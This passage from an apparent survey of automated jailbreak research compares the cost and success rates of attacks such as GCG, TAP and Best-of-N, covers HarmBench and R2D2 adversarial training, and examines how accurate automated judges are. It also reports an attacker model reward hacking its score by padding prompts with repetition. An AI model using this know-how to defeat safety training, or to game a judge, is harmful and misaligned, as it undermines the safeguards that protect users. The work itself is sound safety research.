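| Time per success | 6 h 26 min | 13 min | 87 min |
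| Estimated cost per success | $19.30 | $0.66 | $5.01 |

GPTFuzzer was cheap partly because it tried each new template on all 18 behaviours, which spread the cost of writing the template across them. PAPILLON sent fewer queries to the target than GPTFuzzer but made about ten times as many requests to the outside model. The reported fees also leave out GPU time, the largest expense. At $3 an hour, GPTFuzzer's GPU time would have cost about $9.40, or 20 times its fees.

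AttnGCG took about 21 minutes per behaviour on one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, almost the same as GCG took on an A100 in 2024. The target was slightly larger and AttnGCG does extra calculations, but this kind of search was still slow on newer hardware.

The comparison has limits, some of which Martignago and colleagues acknowledge. A single behaviour shifts the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, the test used only one target, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The PAPILLON paper recommends a budget of 100 queries rather than 500 because it found diminishing returns beyond 100. The scoring also favoured GPTFuzzer, because the judge could review many of its successful templates for each behaviour and had to confirm only one, while AttnGCG submitted a single finished suffix. These limits probably don't explain the whole 15-to-1 gap, but they make the exact ratio unreliable.

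### How budgets affect published results

Researchers with limited budgets leave out some attacks, which limits what their results can show. Mazeika and colleagues excluded two of the methods Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022, including reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning an attacker model for every behaviour was too expensive. HarmBench's ranking of attacks therefore omits the approach that worked best in the 2022 study.

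HarmBench also replaced the commercial models in several attacks with the open model Mixtral to save money, and acknowledged that this could make the attacks less effective. The loss could be large, because in tests by TAP's designers, a weaker evaluator model made the attack fail on almost every request. A low HarmBench score can therefore result from the cheaper model as well as the attack method.

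Developers of defences have an even stronger reason to worry about small computing budgets, because a weak attack makes a defence look good. Nasr and colleagues complain that papers on defences either reuse old attack prompts or run general-purpose attacks with little computing. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports GCG searches on two models and, to save computing, reuses the suffixes from one of them on five others. For 200 requests, running GCG separately on those five would have taken 1,000 more searches. None of the reused suffixes worked on Google's Gemma models, which shows that the suffixes didn't transfer but gives little indication of how well those models would withstand searches run directly on them.

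The size of the query budget can change which attack performs better. He et al. compared TAP with Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request and needs no attacker model. TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries to Llama 3.1 8B, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

Researchers disagree about how to give attacks equal budgets. He and colleagues count queries to the target, because outsiders can't see how much computing a commercial model uses and because companies may block an account that sends too many suspicious requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that equal numbers of queries can require vastly different amounts of computing, so they count arithmetic operations instead. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's original budget, to reproduce it faithfully, and plots success against the number of tokens per query. Queries are the better measure for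 an outsider attacking a commercial service. Computing matters more for a developer testing its own model, since nobody will block its account.

The choice of measure also affects how the attacks compare. In *Fair ASR*, ReNeLLM needed the fewest queries, an average of 3.9 per behaviour, but it called its attacker model repeatedly to rewrite each prompt before sending it. None of the attacks that used an attacker model had both the fewest queries and the least attacker-model use at every level of success.

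### The price of human testers

At the rates Ganguli and colleagues paid in 2022, a crowdworker's attack cost $1.50 to $1.90 in wages. At $3 per GPU-hour, an attempt by Zymet and colleagues' system costs two to four cents, and a 20-minute GCG search costs $1. By this rough measure, attacks written by a language model are at least 40 times cheaper than attacks by crowdworkers, but a GCG suffix costs nearly as much as a crowdworker's attack. If the search takes two hours per prompt, as the 2025 thesis reports, the suffix would cost several times more.

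Skilled attackers cost more than crowdworkers. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for a contest with 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge. More than 500 people took part. The prizes don't include the cost of building the website, running the target models or employing judges to settle disputed results. But the participants beat every challenge, including some on which the automated search had failed.

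The price per attempt isn't enough to tell whether human or automated attacks are better value. Nasr and colleagues warn that people write attacks slowly but may need far fewer of them, and that most entries in an open contest may come from beginners. The 2022 wages also paid for whole conversations with much older models, so they are only a rough guide to what the same work would cost today.

### Is computing the main constraint?

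The strongest evidence that computing power is the main constraint comes from researchers who didn't have enough. Martignago and colleagues tested only 18 behaviours because their computing resources were limited. Mazeika and colleagues had to drop whole methods, and when they trained a model to resist GCG, they reused old test cases because generating new ones took too long. Zymet and colleagues list the amount of computation their system needs as one of its limitations and call for work on making it faster.

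These estimates exclude engineers' time, which can easily cost more than the computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, running GCG on all 400 HarmBench text behaviours costs about $400 for one small model, the same as four hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. A 160-hour month of the engineer's time costs as much as 40 such runs.

HarmBench took far more labour than that. Its researchers spent several months developing the rules for what counts as a success, and often revised them when they came across a reply the rules didn't cover. They also wrote a large set of behaviours by hand, filtered them several times, and had people label 600 replies to check the judge. Other teams can now reuse all of this for free, so the cost of a later experiment includes little of that labour.

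Whether the engineers or the computing cost more depends on how often a team runs the tests. For a single evaluation of a few models, the engineers probably cost more. A company that tests every new version of a large model, or generates fresh attacks throughout training, pays for more computing each time but reuses much of the engineers' work. Training an attacker model, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, also takes a lot of computing before the first test.

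More computing doesn't reliably produce more successes either. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. They expected several independent searches to make better use of a larger query budget, which could raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. In the SBSeg comparison, the method that ran longest had the fewest successes. GPTFuzzer, the cheapest method per success, started from 25 templates that people had already written, and its 47-cent cost doesn't include that work.

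## What did HarmBench show about how widely each attack works?

Developing an attack method is worth a team's effort only if the method works on many behaviours and many models. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench in 2024 to measure how widely attacks work. They used it to compare 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, with the same behaviours and rules for success throughout.

### Why earlier results could not be compared

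By early 2024 many papers had reported promising attacks, but most teams had tested theirs in their own way. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation setups in ten papers. The PAIR paper used 50 requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies, the GPTFuzzer paper used 100 requests and a small trained classifier, and another team checked the replies to 40 requests by hand. The papers also rarely compared the same methods, so nobody could combine their results into one ranking.

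Some sets of requests also repeated the same behaviours in different words. Mazeika and colleagues merged the rewordings in AdvBench, the set that Zou and colleagues had used for GCG, and were left with only 58 distinct behaviours.

Earlier papers also differed in a setting that is easy to overlook, the number of tokens the target may write before the program cuts it off. Mazeika and colleagues varied this limit, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The ASR for the same attack changed by up to 30%. Longer replies gave lower rates, perhaps because they leave more room for a listed phrase to appear. HarmBench fixes the limit at 512 tokens and judges success with a trained classifier that is less sensitive to reply length.

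The number of tries can distort a comparison even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The paper's method drew 392 replies to each request under various settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG was scored on a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. HarmBench removes this advantage by turning off the randomness in the target's replies, so each test case gets one fixed answer.

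### The behaviours and the rule against tuning

HarmBench contains 510 behaviours: 400 use text alone and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. Of the text behaviours, 200 are standard (self-contained requests), 100 are contextual (requests that refer to an accompanying passage of background material), and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics.

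The researchers removed requests that people would often make for innocent reasons. They also wanted many of the behaviours to be ones where a model would help a criminal more than a search engine does. To check this, one of them took 20 requests from each of three sets and spent up to ten minutes searching Google for an answer to each. The searches succeeded for 50% of the AdvBench sample and 55% of the sample from another older set, but for none of the 20 contextual behaviours from HarmBench.

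HarmBench splits its 510 behaviours into 100 for developing methods (the validation set) and 410 for the final test. Researchers may not tune an attack or a defence on the test set. Mazeika and colleagues explain that if researchers adjust a method's settings by hand for each behaviour, "the method is no longer automated". A person who keeps changing the settings until the model produces each behaviour is doing part of the search, even if a program runs every query.

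This rule still allows a team to adapt an attack to each model. The team could spend a month tuning it to a new model with the 100 validation behaviours, as long as they then ran it unchanged on the other 410. A high HarmBench score therefore shows that a method doesn't need an engineer for every behaviour, though it may still need one for every model.

HarmBench also supplies two classifiers, one for use during a search and one for the final score, and its rules forbid optimising against the second.

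### How success varied between models

The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the 400 text behaviours. "Plain request" means the researchers sent the description of the behaviour with no attack.

| | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP | Human templates | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 54.3 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 27.3 | about 25 |
| Models in that average | 19 | 21 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
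| Average on the same 19 models | 54.3 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 34.0 | about 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 39.0 | 24.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 | about 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Not run | Not run | 36.4 | 2.6 | about 9 |
| Claude 2 | Not run | Not run | 2.0 | 0.3 | about 2 |

GCG's published average is nine points higher than TAP's, the largest of any method, but the two averages cover different targets. GCG and AutoDAN need more than the target's replies, so the researchers didn't run them on the eight closed models in the text comparison. They ran TAP on all eight, where it averaged about 27%, and this lowered its overall average. On the 19 open models tested with every method, GCG led TAP by only three points.

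The column for human templates doesn't measure what a skilled person can do, because nobody read the refusals and tried something else. HarmBench inserted each behaviour into a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that chatbot users had shared online. Fixed prompts also go out of date. The templates succeeded 24.5% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but 2.8% on the November version, although plain requests worked more often on the newer model (33.0%, up from 21.3%). OpenAI may have trained the later version to recognise well-known templates.

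Comparing each attack with the plain request shows how much the attack contributed. Zephyr 7B, an open model whose developers had not trained it to avoid harmful replies, complied with about 66% of plain requests. The human templates did no better, and AutoDAN raised the rate by only nine points. AutoDAN contributed far more on Vicuna 7B, where it raised the rate from 24.3% to 66.0%, although its final rate was lower than on Zephyr. Averaging over many weakly defended models can therefore make an attack look more powerful than it is.

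Scores near 75% are also close to the practical maximum for models of this size. AutoDAN's 75.0% on Zephyr combines 97.5% on standard behaviours, 96.0% on contextual ones and 9.0% on copyright. For copyright, a reply counts only if it contains the protected text. A small model may not have memorised that text, in which case no jailbreak can extract it.

At the other extreme, AutoDAN succeeded on 0.5% of behaviours on Llama 2 7B, slightly less than the plain request. Liu and colleagues, who designed AutoDAN, had reported 60.8% on Llama 2. They used different requests and tests for success, and HarmBench's cheaper helper models may have weakened the attack. The published figures don't show how much each difference mattered. But anyone who chose AutoDAN for its original result and ran it as HarmBench did would have had almost no success against Llama 2 7B.

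Every attack in HarmBench had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within a family of models. GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 30.0% on the 13-billion version and 37.5% on the 70-billion version. This differs from the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, in which larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack. In HarmBench, robustness varied much more between families than within them, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to training data and procedures.

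The methods generalised better across behaviours than across models. Apart from copyright, the average success rate was similar for every subject, from cybercrime to harassment, though individual models had their own weak areas. Rates on the validation and test sets were also close, at 54.9% and 54.2% for GCG and 44.1% and 45.4% for TAP. A method that works on a sample of behaviours will probably work on many others on the same model, but success on Vicuna is weak evidence of success on Llama 2.

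### Reusing attacks on other models

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether attacks developed on one set of models would work on others. They optimised GCG suffixes on four open models, two Llama 2 and two Vicuna, and tried them on the closed models. The suffixes succeeded about 20% of the time on average, from 2.6% on Claude 2.1 to 42.5% on a version of GPT-3.5.

Transfer worked better for TAP. HarmBench ran it once against GPT-4 and reused the resulting prompts on every other model. Across the eight closed models, these prompts succeeded about 32% of the time, compared with 27% when TAP ran a new search for each model. Reusing prompts also requires no further search.

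Surprisingly, the reused prompts beat the ones tailored to each model. This is most likely because GPT-4 judged the attempts in the run that produced the reused prompts, while the cheaper Mixtral judged them in the other runs, and TAP depends heavily on its evaluator. If that is the reason, one expensive search with a good judge produced better attacks than many cheap searches with a poor one. But the reused prompts hardly worked on the three Claude models, where they succeeded 0.8% to 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% for TAP's fresh searches.

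### R2D2: training against one attack

Developers want attacks partly so they can train models to resist them. Earlier researchers had trained a model on a fixed list of harmful prompts, with poor results. Generating new GCG suffixes throughout training would have taken too long, so Mazeika and colleagues proposed a compromise called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, which maintains a pool of 180 attacks and keeps improving them as the model changes.

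Each of the 500 rounds of training runs as follows:

1. The program draws eight test cases from the pool.
2. It improves each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. It updates the model to resist the improved attacks.

Every 50 rounds the program resets a fifth of the pool, which keeps the attacks varied. The training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_away + L_toward + L_SFT

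L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(r | x)

Here x is the attack, t is the agreeing opening that GCG targets, and r is a fixed refusal. The away loss penalises the model for giving the agreeing opening a high probability. The loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. The toward loss rewards the refusal. L_SFT comes from ordinary training on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

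The R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100 chips, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating a new suffix each time would have required 500 × 8 = 4,000 full GCG searches. At 20 minutes each, the searches alone would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours, or a week on the same eight chips. By reusing the pool, R2D2 needed 20,000 GCG steps instead of two million.

The natural comparison is with Zephyr 7B, because it comes from the same base model. The table gives success rates in per cent on all text behaviours.

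| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Human templates | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 was the most resistant to GCG of all the models tested, and it kept most of its general ability. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat model from the same base. But TAP worked almost as well on R2D2 as on Zephyr. The gap between the two attacks was wider on the 200 standard behaviours, where GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

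R2D2's protection carried over mainly to attacks that resemble GCG. AutoDAN writes readable prompts, but like GCG it chooses them by how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing, and R2D2's training lowers that likelihood. The protection carried over less to PAIR and TAP, which rely on a judge that reads the whole reply. They also disguise the request in ordinary prose, and R2D2's training did not include prompts of that kind. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a developer may need to train against several kinds of attack.

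That conclusion means automation takes more work. If one method that needed little compute could stand in for all the others, a developer could run it unchanged throughout training. R2D2's results suggest that somebody has to assemble a varied set of attacks and keep adding to it, because a model can become almost immune to one attack and remain vulnerable to others. A developer who had tested R2D2 only with GCG, for example, would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

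### What the benchmark cannot show

HarmBench's 2024 results cover Llama 2, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and other models that are now several generations old. Most of the behaviours it tests are single requests that call for a single reply. It doesn't test prompt injections or attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

An attack succeeds in HarmBench if the model only attempts the forbidden task, so code for a malicious program counts even if it contains errors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's willingness from its competence. The scores therefore measure how often refusals fail, but are a poor measure of how much harm would follow.

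Fixing each reply also has a drawback, because users of a real chatbot can ask again and get a different answer. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The researchers note that some of those requests were barely harmful, but the result suggests that a single fixed reply can understate what a persistent user would get.

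HarmBench's largest omission is defences outside the model, such as filters that screen prompts and replies. Mazeika and colleagues left them out because a fair test requires an adaptive attack, one revised to suit the defence. HarmBench therefore excludes the kind of testing that Nasr and colleagues did in 2025, where engineers are hardest to replace.

The companies behind Claude and Gemini applied filters that outside testers couldn't switch off, so TAP's 2.0% success rate on Claude 2 may reflect a well-trained model, a good filter or both.

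### HarmBench in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often use HarmBench to evaluate new attacks. Zymet and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare their system at Capital One with other adaptive methods, and *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) calls it a widely adopted standard.

Some of the older target models are no longer useful for comparing the strongest attacks, because success rates against them are already close to 100%. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) had a language model design whole attack systems and kept the best design from each generation. Its success rates on HarmBench's standard behaviours were 96% against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3 8B. In 2024, the best attack on Llama 2 7B had reached only 34.5% on the same category.

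AgenticRed's search used HarmBench's final classifier as the judge, which HarmBench's rules forbid because a search can tailor its attacks to a particular judge. Yuan and colleagues also scored the attacks with the judge from StrongREJECT, another benchmark, whose scores range from 0 to 1 and depend on how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. On Llama 2 7B, AgenticRed averaged 0.58 and an earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 0.12. This suggests the improvement is real, though the 96% score may overstate it.

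Newer commercial models are also vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack systems they evolved on small open models reached a 100% success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a different attack succeeded on 75% of the full HarmBench set on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a related coding model. In a later test on GPT-5.6 Sol, after the researchers had disclosed the attack and the models had changed, one version of it succeeded on 41.3% of 80 behaviours and another on 25.0%. The drop suggests that the newer model is harder to attack in this way, but it doesn't show whether the model also resists other jailbreaks.

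A new generation of models is not always harder to attack than the last. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with an evolutionary search, three times each. The average success rates for Gemma 1 through 4 were 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%, so the third generation was the easiest to attack and the fourth the hardest. Plain requests succeeded between 4.6% and 11.3% of the time. The three runs on Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, so a single run could have made it look safer than Gemma 4's average or nearly as weak as Gemma 3.

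An earlier version of the Gemma paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, the success rate for Gemma 4 is 33.9% instead of 12.3%. Two years after HarmBench set out to standardise such figures, a different definition of success could still nearly triple the result.

Studies also differ in how much of HarmBench they use. *For Research Purpose Only* ran its main tests on the 80 text behaviours in the validation set, which Mazeika and colleagues meant for development. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) selects 50 behaviours, and Martignago and colleagues had the resources for only 18. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* describes the whole benchmark as 159 behaviours, close to the number of standard ones in the test set. Leaving out just the copyright behaviours can raise a score a great deal, as AutoDAN's results on Zephyr show. Small samples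 also add chance error. With 50 behaviours and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate can easily be 14 points too high or too low.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. HarmBench solved part of this problem with one published set of behaviours and settings, but later researchers can still choose to use only some of them.

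Another criticism, made in *CourtGuard* (2026), is that HarmBench combines the policies of several companies, so its behaviours don't always match other standards of harm. This matters most for borderline requests, such as computer security questions that both defenders and criminals might ask. A company with its own policy would have to check which behaviours it forbids before treating a HarmBench score as a measure of its product's safety.

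Publishing the benchmark created another weakness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers can train models on public prompts and optimise against public judges, which improves scores without making the models more robust. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps the attacks in its own benchmark secret. The benchmark sends each request to the model both plainly and in disguise, and reports the difference. Across eight open models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests, possibly because they had learned to recognise the disguise or failed to understand it.

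The average rise of 7.57 points is far smaller than the success rates in most papers on new attacks, but the MLCommons team used only known, single-turn techniques and didn't adapt them to each model. The test therefore measures how well old attacks still work more than what a determined attacker could achieve. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test without permission.

Benchmark results may depend more on the judge than on the prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran the prompts from five benchmarks similar to HarmBench on 13 open models and scored the replies with every benchmark's judge. Changing the judge typically moved the results more than changing the prompts, though the difference was only marginally significant with so few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one in the middle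 moved nine places. In the most extreme case, a benchmark's own judge rated 97% of the replies unsafe, while another benchmark's judge gave that rating to 12% of the same replies.

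## Can an attack's success be judged without a person?

An automated search produces far more replies than anyone could read, so most studies use a program to judge whether each attack succeeded. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human annotators. Programs can match human judgments closely on some sets of replies but do much worse on others. When few attacks succeed, even a small error rate can distort the result.

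### Steering the search and reporting the result

During an automated attack, a judge's scores can determine which attempts the program builds on. Afterwards, the judge's verdicts can be used to calculate the published attack success rate.

If the same judge guides the search and scores the final results, the search can overfit to it. Every judge counts some harmless replies as successful attacks. A search that tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones will collect some of these mistakes along with the real successes, and the same judge will repeat them in the final count. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues point out that the original evaluations of PAIR and TAP both had this problem. HarmBench uses a separate classifier for each job, built on different base models. They considered the two classifiers different enough, but the final classifier still made 26 of the 51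 errors that the search classifier made on human-labelled replies. About half of the search classifier's mistakes could therefore carry over into the final score.

The search for attacks can tolerate a less accurate judge than the final count of successes can. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, trained a verifier to predict from a prompt alone how many of six small models it would defeat, so they didn't have to run the models each time. When the verifier predicted that a prompt would defeat more than three, it was right 68% of the time. That is useful for choosing which prompts to refine, but it would be a poor basis for a published success rate.

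### Why engineers design graded scores

If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a yes-or-no verdict provides about 0.01 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a coin flip. A graded score can distinguish a flat refusal from a partial answer, so the program can keep the prompt that produced the partial answer and vary it.

Engineers have to find a way to measure partial progress for each kind of target. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that detect prompt injections, they gave the attacker the filter's confidence as well as its verdict, so the search could improve its attempts before any got through. For attacks on agents, they relied on ratings and written feedback because they judged that the probability of a target string would not help.

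Even with a graded score, a search can stall at first. Against Data Sentinel, a defence that relies on a secret key, the attacker model's early prompts all scored about equally badly. Midway through training, a few prompts partly worked, and the model then improved rapidly. Against other defences, its score rose more smoothly.

Graded scores also encourage reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they tested StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The attacker model had to make the target model produce a particular phrase, and its score depended on the probability the target assigned to that phrase. When the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the prompt, it learned to fill the prompt with repetition, which language models tend to continue. This raised the score without exposing a weakness in StruQ, so an automated check of the score alone would have reported a success.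 Nasr and colleagues caught such cases by reading the successful attacks themselves, and they advise other researchers to check an attacker model's behaviour as well as its score.

### How HarmBench built and tested its judge

Over several months, people refined HarmBench's rules for judging whether an attack succeeded. The rules require the model's reply to be a clear and substantial instance of the target behaviour. A reply can still pass if it includes a warning, but it fails if it only discusses the behaviour. If the request calls for code, the reply must contain code.

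Mazeika and colleagues built a classifier to apply the rules. They first adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts closely matched the human labels on 600 replies. They then trained a smaller open model, Llama 2 13B, to imitate GPT-4. In each of 15 rounds, both models judged 10,000 to 15,000 new replies, and the researchers added to the training data those on which the models disagreed. Other teams can run the classifier themselves, and it won't change without warning as a commercial model might.

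The table compares this classifier with judges from earlier papers. The second column gives agreement with human labels, and the other three give accuracy on tests with unusual replies, where the model refuses but then complies, writes a harmless paragraph on a random subject, or writes something harmful that nobody asked for. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Refuses, then complies | Harmless paragraph | Unrelated harm |
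|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 69.9 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 75.4 | 68.9 | 96.3 | 35.2 |
| ChatGLM | 64.3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama Guard | 66.9 | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 88.4 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 93.2 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

The list of refusal phrases counted most of the harmless paragraphs as successful attacks because they contained no refusal. GPTFuzzer's classifier recognised harmless text but usually accepted harmful text on the wrong subject. Papers that relied on these judges may have counted some harmless or off-topic replies as successes.

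The 93.2% figure was a large improvement in 2024, but it probably overstates how well the classifier performs. The researchers had tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same 600 replies used for the comparison, and had chosen those replies so that the classifier rated half of them as successes. Nearly all attacks on a robust model fail, so false positives matter much more there.

### How a 5% error rate distorts a 2% success rate

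Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies and succeeds in 20 of them, a true ASR of 2%. The judge labels all 20 successes correctly but has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it also labels 49 of the 980 failures as successes. The reported ASR is 69 out of 1,000, or 6.9%, more than three times the true rate, and 71% of the reported successes are mistakes.

The same judge would distort a high success rate much less. If 500 of the 1,000 attacks had worked, it would have added 25 false successes, and the measured rate would have been 52.5% instead of 50%. The distortion is therefore worst for the safest models, where developers most need to know whether a low rate is accurate. It also makes the differences between those models look smaller. Attacks on a model with a true ASR of 4% succeed twice as often as attacks on one with 2%, but with this judge the measured rates would be 8.8% and 6.9%.

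A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

r = s × θ + f × (1 − θ), so θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here θ is the true success rate, r is the reported rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the judge's false-positive rate. In the example, (0.069 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) recovers the true rate of 0.02.

People still have to supply s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a sample labelled by both people and the judge, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the result. A small sample is too imprecise when the success rate is low. If the judge counted 5 of 100 failed attacks as successes, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which would put the corrected ASR in the example anywhere from 5% to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*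 (2026) adds that researchers need to justify using one set of error rates for several models. A company that tests ten models may therefore need ten sets of human labels.

An automated judge can also report nearly the right success rate while missing most of the successful attacks. In a study by Wan and colleagues, one person labeled 1,040 replies to GCG attacks and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 replies as successes, or 5.6%, but only 13 of them were real. It missed the other 35 successes and wrongly flagged 45 of the 992 failures, a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Many of these false positives were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A developer who used the flagged replies to find weaknesses would have spent most of the time reading replies to failed attacks.

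### How accurate judges were in 2025 and 2026

In some recent checks, AI judges' results were close to people's. *RedDarwin* (2026) had two people rate 100 replies that a DeepSeek model had also judged. They agreed with the model on 95% and 96% of the replies, and found success rates of 42% and 45%, compared with the model's 47%. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, although similar totals don't prove that they marked the same replies.

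Diao and colleagues found much larger differences between judges. Three human experts labelled 200 samples from AutoRed and 200 from an older attack, ReNeLLM, and the researchers treated the majority vote as correct. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. On AutoRed's samples, Llama Guard 2 scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.77, Claude 0.73 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 0.26. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 0.41 on these samples but 0.69 on ReNeLLM's, so a judge may be much less accurate on one attack than on another.

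The harshest assessment is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human ratings of 6,642 replies to attacks on four open models. A judge based on StrongREJECT had marked all of these replies harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.) The researchers then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from this set. Their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

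The judges' near-chance accuracy may not hold for replies in general, because the sample left out every reply that the StrongREJECT judge had marked safe, including all the plain refusals that most judges recognise easily. That judge had wrongly marked every remaining harmless reply as harmful. *RedDarwin*'s sample was not restricted in this way, and its judge was a newer general-purpose model. These two factors probably explain much of the difference in results. The harder sample is still relevant to automated red-teaming, because an attack that searches for high scores also collects harmless replies that a judge wrongly marks as harmful.

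The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge accepts any of the replies. Even if the judge wrongly accepted only one reply in 1,000, it would accept about ten of the 10,000 replies from a model that never complied. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several apparent successes for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

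Using several judges doesn't solve the problem either. On some behaviours, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were wrong according to the human labels. Limiting the test to the 41 behaviours the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, but a benchmark built this way leaves out the failures that are hardest to recognise.

The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of attack does. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, ran an improved version of GCG against one model, using three small language models as judges. Each judge answered the same yes-or-no question about whether the reply complied, but the ASR was 6% with a Qwen judge, 10% with a Ministral judge and 88% with a Gemma judge. Each judge also steered its own run of the attack, so the gap reflects differences in both steering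 and scoring. The gap may be smaller with larger or specialised judges, but *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent safety classifiers still differed by about 30% in the ASR they gave for two of its target models.

Davis and colleagues tried to make the judge's task easier by reversing the question:

1. A language model reads only the reply and writes the request that the reply actually answers.
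2. Another call to the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. The model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original, or neither.
4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

Suppose somebody asks for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent, and the target warns parents to keep detergent away from children. Checking the reply against a list of refusal phrases would count this as a success, because the warning contains none of them. The new method would reconstruct a request for safety advice from the reply, which doesn't match the original request. It reduced the range between the three judges from 82 points to 12 and almost never counted a refusal as a success. But it missed many real successes, especially when a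 reply didn't contain enough to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe.

### When the verdict needs an expert

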